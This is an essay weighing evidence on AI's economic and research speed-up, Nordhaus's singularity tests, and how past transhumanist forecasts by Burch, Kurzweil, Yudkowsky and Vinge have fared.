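In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about three times as fast. They put the multiplier for value at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. An earlier METR experiment gives good reason to distrust such self-reports. In the first half of 2025, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it.

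METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools but got unreliable results. METR (2026) reported that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who took part probably gained less from it than those who refused. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than before, but it could no longer measure by how much.

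Output is easier to count than time, though it is not always worth counting. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in July 2026, argued that on standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's productivity. The answer depends on how much finished work the extra code produces. Suppose that each doubling of the code adds only 20 percent to the finished work. Eight times the code is three doublings, so it would yield

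1.2³ ≈ 1.7 times the finished work

The 20 percent figure is invented, but it shows how much counting code can overstate the real gain. More's argument about adoption also applies at this scale. When writing code takes much less time, reviewing it, testing it and deciding what to build become the bottleneck.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, worked out how an approaching singularity would show up in economic statistics. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2021. He defined the singularity as the point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply.

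His answer depends on how easily computing can replace other things. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the simplest version of such a model,

spending on computing ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of computing)^(1 − σ)

Suppose that computing becomes a hundred times cheaper relative to everything else. If σ is 1.5, businesses and consumers buy so much more of it that spending on computing rises tenfold relative to spending on everything else. If that continues, computing becomes most of the economy, and the economy grows as fast as computing does. If σ is 0.5, relative spending on computing falls to a tenth of what it was. Computing becomes almost free, and growth then depends on whatever is still scarce. Light is an example of the second case, since it became thousands of times cheaper without coming to dominate household budgets. Hanson had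 made the same point in 1998 about nearly free electricity.

Nordhaus looked for substitution in two places. Consumers might shift their spending towards information goods, but he found little sign of this. Businesses might replace workers with computing equipment and software. If so, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital should grow faster than output, and a rising share of income should go to owners of capital. Computers and software should also make up more of the capital stock. Five of his seven tests on the business side came out negative. In the two positive tests, capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were rising, but so slowly that he put the crossing about a century away or more.

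Nordhaus's method is good because it specifies the signs in advance and uses data that governments already collect. But he extrapolated from decades in which computers could do only narrow tasks. If σ changes when machines can do most office work, the old trends are a poor guide to the date. Hanson compared such a change to rising water suddenly flooding a plateau.

His data came from before the public used language models. One of the signs he examined, the share of information technology in capital, is probably rising much faster now. Alphabet alone plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, equal to more than half a percent of annual US GDP.

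The most important sign, accelerating productivity, is still weak. US output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. That is faster than the roughly 1.5 percent of the 2010s but no faster than the decade around the dot-com boom, when growth was close to 3 percent. World output is growing by about 3 percent a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Nothing in these figures resembles a new growth mode, and some of the recent growth comes from building data centres, not yet from using them.

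Max More predicted this delay between AI's abilities and its effect on national output, based on the history of computers in business. Someone who expects a hard takeoff would also predict these figures, because they think the economy won't have time to respond. The data count against the view that AI this capable would already have raised growth in rich countries well above its usual range.

### Employment and Vinge's sign

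Vinge's second sign of an approaching Singularity was lasting technological unemployment, not jobs moving from one sector to another. A fall in office hiring would count only if technology also kept people from finding other work.

The reason is hard to establish, because other things changed around the time language models became popular. In the year to spring 2023, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates from nearly zero to about 5 percent, which hits technology and finance companies especially hard. Many of those companies had also hired far more people than usual during the pandemic, so they would probably have cut back on hiring even without AI.

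Comparing groups of workers gives better evidence about cause than a national total. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford made this comparison in 2025 using payroll records. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. The difference remained after they allowed for shocks that affected whole companies, such as higher interest rates. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations had not fallen. That autumn, however, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT appeared.

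Both findings can be true, since people in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some office jobs, but neither study found the general, lasting lack of work that Vinge described. This fits the gradual view, in which machines take over some tasks while people keep the rest. But it is very weak evidence against a hard takeoff, which would not depend on the labour market.

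### Observations that would decide between the views

METR's measurement is the most useful one to repeat. If Anthropic's pace in late 2027 is still about twice that of 2024 and 2025, with computing growing as before, AI's help would look like the kind of one-time gain Hanson described, with each improvement getting harder about as fast as the researchers get better. If the pace is four times the old one by then and eight times a few months later, each gain is producing the next one sooner, and Yudkowsky's threshold is close. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year, so it may be clear fairly soon which is happening.

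Google's figure of 88 percent is worth following for the same reason. If people have to help with only a tenth of code changes and research is still no more than two or three times as fast, something other than human labour is limiting it, most likely computing power for experiments. If research speeds up sharply as the human share approaches zero, human labour was the bottleneck.

One test of Hanson's account of shared progress is how far the leading company is ahead of its rivals. Its lead has been a matter of months. If that lead grew to a year or more while the company used its best models only internally, the company would resemble UberTool.

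If Hanson's forecast is right, economic statistics would give some warning. He expected output to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, so statisticians would record growth of 10 or 20 percent before it went higher, whereas after a hard takeoff they might never publish the figures. Vinge's sign would appear as a fall in total hours worked across many occupations and several countries while output rises. Interest rates and overhiring could not easily produce that combination, because a slump normally reduces output too.

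Several of these observations depend on what the companies disclose. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that each laboratory adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and pass each one only when it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone could therefore miss an acceleration from that stage of training.

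## How accurate were the dated predictions?

Many of the dates that transhumanists named around 2000 have now passed. Scoring them means separating what a writer expected from what he intended or only hoped for. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala classed a plan as a conditional prediction that it will reach its goal if somebody carries it out. Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI by 2010 was a prediction of this kind. He dropped most of the plan within a year, so the missed date does not show that it would have failed. His dates for nanotechnology were ordinary forecasts, and his hour-by-hour account of a Singularity on 8 January 2008 was a hope.

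### Burch's timeline and Finney's denial

The Extropians tested their own foresight. On 9 May 1998 Greg Burch, a Texas lawyer and a director of the Extropy Institute, posted a list of what he expected in rich countries by 2000 and by 2005, on topics ranging from processor speeds to tax law. Eight days later he added looser scenarios for 2005 to 2015.

In April 1999 Burch told the list that he was still pretty happy with the timeline. Finney then went through the items for 2000 and disputed about 90 percent of them, even allowing Burch until the end of 2003. Finney thought there was too much inertia for technology to change society much in four years, and that any real surprises would be ones neither man had foreseen. Burch (1999), in *Near-Term Scenarios*, replied the next day that he was "flat-out amazed". He could buy a 17-inch flat screen down the street for $900, and he knew lawyers who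 already dictated to their computers. He believed that people in rich countries were accepting new technology faster than before, and asked whether Finney saw a limit to this.

The dozen items below all have a fairly clear outcome.

| Burch's item for about 2000 | Finney in 1999 | By the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat screens common | no | yes |
| Practical virtual reality for consumers | no | no; good headsets went on sale in 2016 |
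| A few disposable mobile phones | no | no, apart from announcements |
| Cars with built-in mobile communications | no | yes |
| First human clone announced | no clones | one announcement, no evidence |
| AIDS a non-lethal chronic disease | "Not in Africa" | largely, for treated patients in rich countries |
| Angiostatin and endostatin highly effective against cancer | probably not | no |
| Arrays of microscopes on a chip building with atoms | "No way" | no |
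| Competitive hybrid cars | not without subsidies | mostly yes |
| Practical private electronic cash | very doubtful | none that lasted; Bitcoin began in 2009 |
| Commercial smart contracts | no | no; they spread after 2015 |
| US tax code simplified | "Absolutely not" | no |

The two men did not really disagree about AIDS, since Burch was writing about rich countries. Of the other eleven items, Finney was right about eight and Burch about three. But Finney had rejected all eleven, so anyone who rejected every item would have done equally well. He admitted that saying no was "the safer bet". To show more skill than that, a forecaster has to identify the few items that will come true.

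Finney got a chance to do this in March 2001, when a subscriber asked for volunteers to search the archives for failed predictions. He conceded that Burch had come much closer than he had thought possible. He called his denial of phones in cars "pretty dumb", because General Motors had been selling them since 1997. He also changed his mind about flat screens, took disposable phones more seriously, and thought a human clone was now reasonably possible within two or three years. His new views on car phones and flat screens improved his forecasts, but those on disposable phones and cloning made them worse. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religion that believes in alien creators, announced a cloned baby but never produced any evidence. Burch had predicted only that somebody would announce a clone, so his prediction could generously be counted as correct.

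Finney's doubts about electronic cash were correct for the years he was judging, but a decade after expressing them he received the first bitcoin payment.

Burch scored his own predictions in the same week. He thought he had been too optimistic about space, slightly too cautious about computers, and "spot-on" about medicine and biotechnology. The first two judgements have held up. But in medicine he had expected doctors to cure Alzheimer's disease and eradicate AIDS by 2005, and human cryopreservation to reach "near perfection". None of this had happened by 2026. Nobody has revived a cryopreserved person, and *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), by McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues including Max More, was still collecting forecasts of the field's progress.

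Burch's cancer prediction shows one way such mistakes happen. He posted his list six days after *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about angiostatin and endostatin, two compounds that had shrunk mouse tumours by cutting off their blood supply. He said he would make a fairly large bet on them. Dan Fabulich, who answered Burch's call for rival timelines, had already correctly predicted that the drugs would work much less well in people than in mice.

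Fabulich also thought that by 2005 nobody would have an assembler and everyone would have a mobile phone. He was less accurate about processors. He expected 4 GHz chips for under $1,000, but clock speeds stalled just below 4 GHz in 2004. Clemmensen, the Singularitarian who suggested the self-optimizing compiler, predicted that daily life would hardly change by 2000. He then wrote "Sorry, but early nanotech is in use by 2005", and gave outcomes ranging from social upheaval to the Singularity.

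Burch's best forecast, in his scenarios for 2005 to 2015, was that towards the end of the period autonomous software agents would become important economic actors and AI assistants would do much of the work of design and engineering. This is now happening, about ten years late. He also expected the law to treat software agents like human ones, which it does not. He predicted that full molecular nanotechnology would come after 2015, because controlling it would require an enormous amount of information. His main theme was virtual reality. He thought people would consume fewer real luxuries once they could pay $100 for a simulated Lamborghini that gave them 80 percent of the experience of a real one, but few people now replace luxuries with simulations.

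### The 1995 forecasts and the EXTRO4 timeline

In 1995, before Burch made his list, Drexler, Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither had happened by 2026, so any estimates for earlier years were wrong, and later ones can't be judged yet.

Drexler also predicted in *Wired* in 1993 that around 2015 electronic devices would shrink to the size of molecules and "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". Elon University has preserved the forecast in a collection of old predictions. The fastest supercomputer of 1993 did roughly 10¹¹ operations per second, so a million of them would do 10¹⁷. A good phone in 2015 reached a few times 10¹¹, which matched a few of those supercomputers rather than a million.

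The Extropian FAQ gave 2035 as the most common guess for the beginning of the Singularity. Hibbert and colleagues supported it with a calculation that counts the computers an employer could buy for the cost of one engineer. They put the brain at 10¹⁷ bits per second and a 300 MHz processor at about 2 × 10¹⁰. A hundred such computers would then do 2 × 10¹² bits per second, a fifty-thousandth of a brain. At two years per doubling,

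2 × log₂(50,000) ≈ 31 years

Counting from 1998, this gives 2029, six years before the date it was meant to support. The FAQ's two-year doubling time has proved more accurate than Kurzweil's ever-shorter ones.

The most ambitious attempt came in 1999. In *EXTRO4*, Burch (1999) announced that he and other Texan Extropians would collect forecasts for 2000 to 2020 on a website, discuss them at that August's conference in California and publish a combined timeline. Finney tried the site and found over a hundred topics, many of them undefined. He asked whether "Expectation of Immortality" meant the year he expected people to become immortal or the year the public would come to expect it. He also noticed that he couldn't choose a date after 2020.

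That gap would have spoiled the results. One of the clearer topics was human-equivalent AI, which nobody had by 2020, so everyone who chose a date had to be wrong. A survey that excludes late answers makes its participants look more optimistic than they are. Another topic was a computer capable of a billion calculations per second, but Apple was advertising a desktop machine that fast less than two months later.

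In January 1999 Finney had suggested a simpler rule. He said nuclear fusion, AI and space colonies had all been predicted to be twenty years away since the 1950s, and he expected nanotechnology and AI to remain in the future while something unexpected, like the internet, changed the world. Players of a forecasting game he followed predicted nanotechnology would arrive in the early 2020s. That was too early, though less so than Yudkowsky's forecast. Finney's rule has been more accurate than either forecast on nanotechnology, but on AI it held for about twenty years and then failed.

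### Who should mark Kurzweil's predictions?

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 at length. His forecasts have therefore been graded more thoroughly than anyone else's in the group, though the grades vary widely.

| Judges | Year predicted | Statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 2009 | 147 | 86% | not comparable |
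| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Volunteers from the site Youtopia | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

Kurzweil made his first count in reply to a blogger who had listed seven apparent failures. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), the science journalist John Rennie reports that Kurzweil called 89 predictions "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He considered three more partly correct, two about ten years off and one wrong.

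Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, wanted judges other than Kurzweil and his critics. He broke the chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked for help on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine finished some of the work (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*). They rated each statement from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". The table counts grades 1 and 2 as right and 4 and 5 as wrong. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment" (Armstrong 2013, *Assessing Kurzweil*).

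Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret the wording of the predictions. Kurzweil had written that by 2009 people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. This is false if "computer" means a machine one sits at, but closer to true if it includes every device with a chip. He also defended a prediction that eyeglasses would project images into the eye by pointing out that he had never said such displays would be common. Rennie objected that Kurzweil accused his critics of reading too literally, but relied on literal readings himself when they helped him.

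The score also depends on how predictions are divided into statements. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A forecaster who added one safe remark to every bold claim would still score 50 percent if all the bold claims failed. A stricter judge, who required every part of a prediction to be right, thought 10 to 20 percent was a fairer score for Kurzweil.

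Some predictions also succeed or fail together. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a person could forecast the speed of computers for each of a thousand consecutive minutes, and nearly all the forecasts would have the same result. Several of Kurzweil's statements about cheap, fast hardware have a milder form of this problem.

A percentage also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was far better than chance, but nobody could say what score to expect by chance. Rennie made this point about Kurzweil's most celebrated success, his 1990 forecast of a society that used networked computers for everyday tasks. France had been giving terminals to telephone subscribers since 1981, and by 1987 the French were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and chat with strangers.

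Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers and 3,078 ratings. About half the ratings were plain "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements. They rated all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance. For example, Kurzweil expected that ordinary phone calls would include three-dimensional images and that people would often prefer simulated touch even when their partner was nearby. The best-scoring statement was that a human underclass would still exist. The second best was a more impressive prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political issue because databases recorded almost everything they did.

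Kurzweil had also expected computers to produce uninterrupted economic growth until 2019, but 2009 fell in the worst recession since the Second World War. Alex Knapp, reviewing Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 in *Forbes*, judged most of them wrong, and *The New Atlantis* singled out this one from his review.

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right but early. If he is ten years too optimistic, most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he thinks, they should come true in 2039, since he was looking twenty years ahead. Some have come true since 2019. Most meetings and lessons moved online for a time in 2020 because of a pandemic, though the technology had been ready for years. Machine translation and conversation with computers have improved for the reasons he gave, so his forecasts about software would score higher in 2026 than they did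 in 2020, but those about carbon-nanotube chips and simulated touch would not.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges converse in writing with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on the rules in advance, and the loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

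Under the rules, three judges each spend two hours with each of four candidates, three humans and one computer. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three humans.

Machines have already passed shorter tests. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people talk for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. A two-hour test gives a suspicious judge far more opportunity to find a weakness. Companies also usually train their chatbots to admit that they are AIs, so somebody would have to prepare one for the contest. Kapor cannot win before the deadline, but Kurzweil's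 side looks much stronger than it did in 2010, when Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered the timetable highly unrealistic.

### Yudkowsky's dates and Garfinkel's criticism

Yudkowsky's predicted date for the Singularity kept getting earlier. In January 2001 a reader recalled that he had first predicted 2035, then 2025, and was now predicting 2008. Yudkowsky replied that his range still went up to 2020, but that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity". The main reason he gave was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers.

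He also argued that because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, the brain needs huge numbers of them mainly to do quickly what a fast processor could do one step at a time. This cut his estimate of the computing required by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that brings the date forward by 15 to 20 years, which alone could account for most of the move from 2025 to 2008. The AI that succeeded instead used as much parallel computing as its developers could buy.

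That July, Yudkowsky told people under forty that they had "a cast-iron guarantee" of not dying of old age. The oldest of them are about 65 in 2026, so it is too early to judge that prediction. In 2000 he gave a 95 percent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, but it did not. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss only one in twenty such ranges.

In 2022 the AI policy researcher Ben Garfinkel used this record to argue that Yudkowsky's present view, that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, deserves no more weight than the view of any other intelligent person who has studied the question for years. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably lead to extinction. It also quotes his institute's 2001 estimate that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and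 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel saw a pattern of overconfidence in dramatic views, and complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly drawn that lesson from these forecasts.

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time, and that he tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. They also pointed out that the institute had called its estimate "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Their other main objection was that Garfinkel had chosen only failures, which could make any prominent thinker look foolish. Garfinkel had said that he was cherry-picking, and that a complete survey would give a better impression.

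The selection objection is the most serious, because a few chosen mistakes cannot show how often someone is wrong. Youth and disavowal are reasons to expect better forecasts later, but they do not remove a failed prediction from the record, as one of Garfinkel's supporters answered. Yudkowsky had earlier defended his younger self by saying that hardly anyone in 1999 attached probabilities to such forecasts. That defense does not apply to the nanotechnology forecast of the following year, which did include probabilities. He now thinks naming particular years harms clear thinking and mostly avoids it. This may be wise, but it makes his recent views harder to test.

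The record is therefore a good reason not to accept his confidence on trust. It provides almost no evidence about whether his arguments about AI are correct, but people can examine those arguments directly.

### Is Vinge's forecast still alive?

Vinge's 1993 paper contains two dated claims that people often confuse. He wrote in the abstract, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He presented the paper at the end of March 1993, so that period ended in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. He was wrong on the natural reading of his sentence, because nobody had created a superhuman intelligence by then. A defender could say that Vinge promised only the means, and that the chips of 2023 might have been enough for someone who knew what to run on them, but nobody can test this yet.

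But Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. His forecast should be judged by this claim, which is still open. As he expected, the event did not happen before 2005. Machines now surpass experts at some intellectual tasks, but none yet does so across the whole range of human thought, and four years remain until 2030.

A rough calculation shows what the long wait does to the forecast. Suppose that "surprised" meant a 5 percent chance that the event would come before 2005, a 5 percent chance that it would come after 2030 or never, and a 90 percent chance spread evenly over the 26 years between. By the end of 2026, 22 of those years will have passed. The last four had a 14 percent chance, compared with 5 percent for everything later, so

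chance that it still happens by 2030 = 14 ÷ (14 + 5) ≈ 74%

The calculation shows only that someone who trusted Vinge's window in 1993 need not abandon it merely because most of it has passed without a Singularity. The numbers are not Vinge's, and the calculation ignores everything that has happened in AI.

Today's professional forecasters expect a longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records on shorter-term questions. Moravec's date for machines that rival human intelligence was also 2050, and More's best guess for his Surge was the middle of the century.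 The milestones differ, and a machine could be superhuman at research while failing at some ordinary profession. The panel answered in April and May, before several of the year's most capable models came out.

### Do experts forecast AI better than other people?

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 study is often cited for finding that experts' predictions about AI look just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. The column thought to identify experts recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument, so Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake, and Armstrong supplied new figures from the same data, sorting people by occupation.

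| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. Researchers on general AI are about as optimistic as futurists, perhaps because people who think general AI is near are more likely to work on it. The figures measure optimism rather than accuracy. Any forecast of 10 to 25 years made before the end of 2001 has now expired, whichever group made it.

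*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI research, and Kurzweil's book. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement. Moravec's hardware forecast, whose assumptions anyone could check and change, has held up much better than Yudkowsky's estimate for his own untested design.

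### Which kinds of prediction did better?

Forecasts about computers and communications did best, as they had in an older set of predictions. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel grade the list in 2002. The panel judged about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in each other field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that studied such gradings, reports that one of the best-rated items was the many uses of lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. Albright's panellists disagreed greatly about how many forecasts had come true, as Kurzweil's judges did later.

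Computing had a long, steady trend that forecasters could extend, and sales of each improvement paid for the next. Medicine had no such trend, and most treatments that work in mice fail in the years of human trials that follow. Burch and Kurzweil were therefore badly wrong to take early news about cancer drugs as a sign of imminent success. Kurzweil did hedge, though oddly. In his book, an interviewer from the future tells him that the drugs have largely eliminated cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he had not been willing to predict this.

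Forecasts that depended on what people would want did worse than forecasts of what machines could do. Burch expected telecommuting to be everywhere by 2005, and Kurzweil expected remote meetings to be normal by 2019. The equipment existed in time, but most people preferred to work in an office and did so until the pandemic closed offices in 2020. Nearly every forecaster overestimated virtual reality, which also suffered from low demand and needed hardware that was difficult to build.

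Extrapolation gave a good date for cheap hardware, but no trend available in 2000 showed when somebody would find the right software for AI. People who based their predictions on their own AI designs were far too early. Finney predicted further disappointment because the field had a history of it. He was right for two decades, but had no way to know when the pattern would end.

The dated predictions would be easier to judge if more forecasters had recorded how confident they were. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) describes 107 forecasts about 2025 that a team of professional futurists made in the 1990s. The team considered 83 of them highly probable and the other 24 slightly less so, which lets anyone check whether the more confident forecasts came true more often. Burch and Kurzweil made few such distinctions, so a simple count treats their wildest guesses and their safest ones alike.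 Yudkowsky did state his confidence in numbers, which makes his nanotechnology forecast the easiest to fault.
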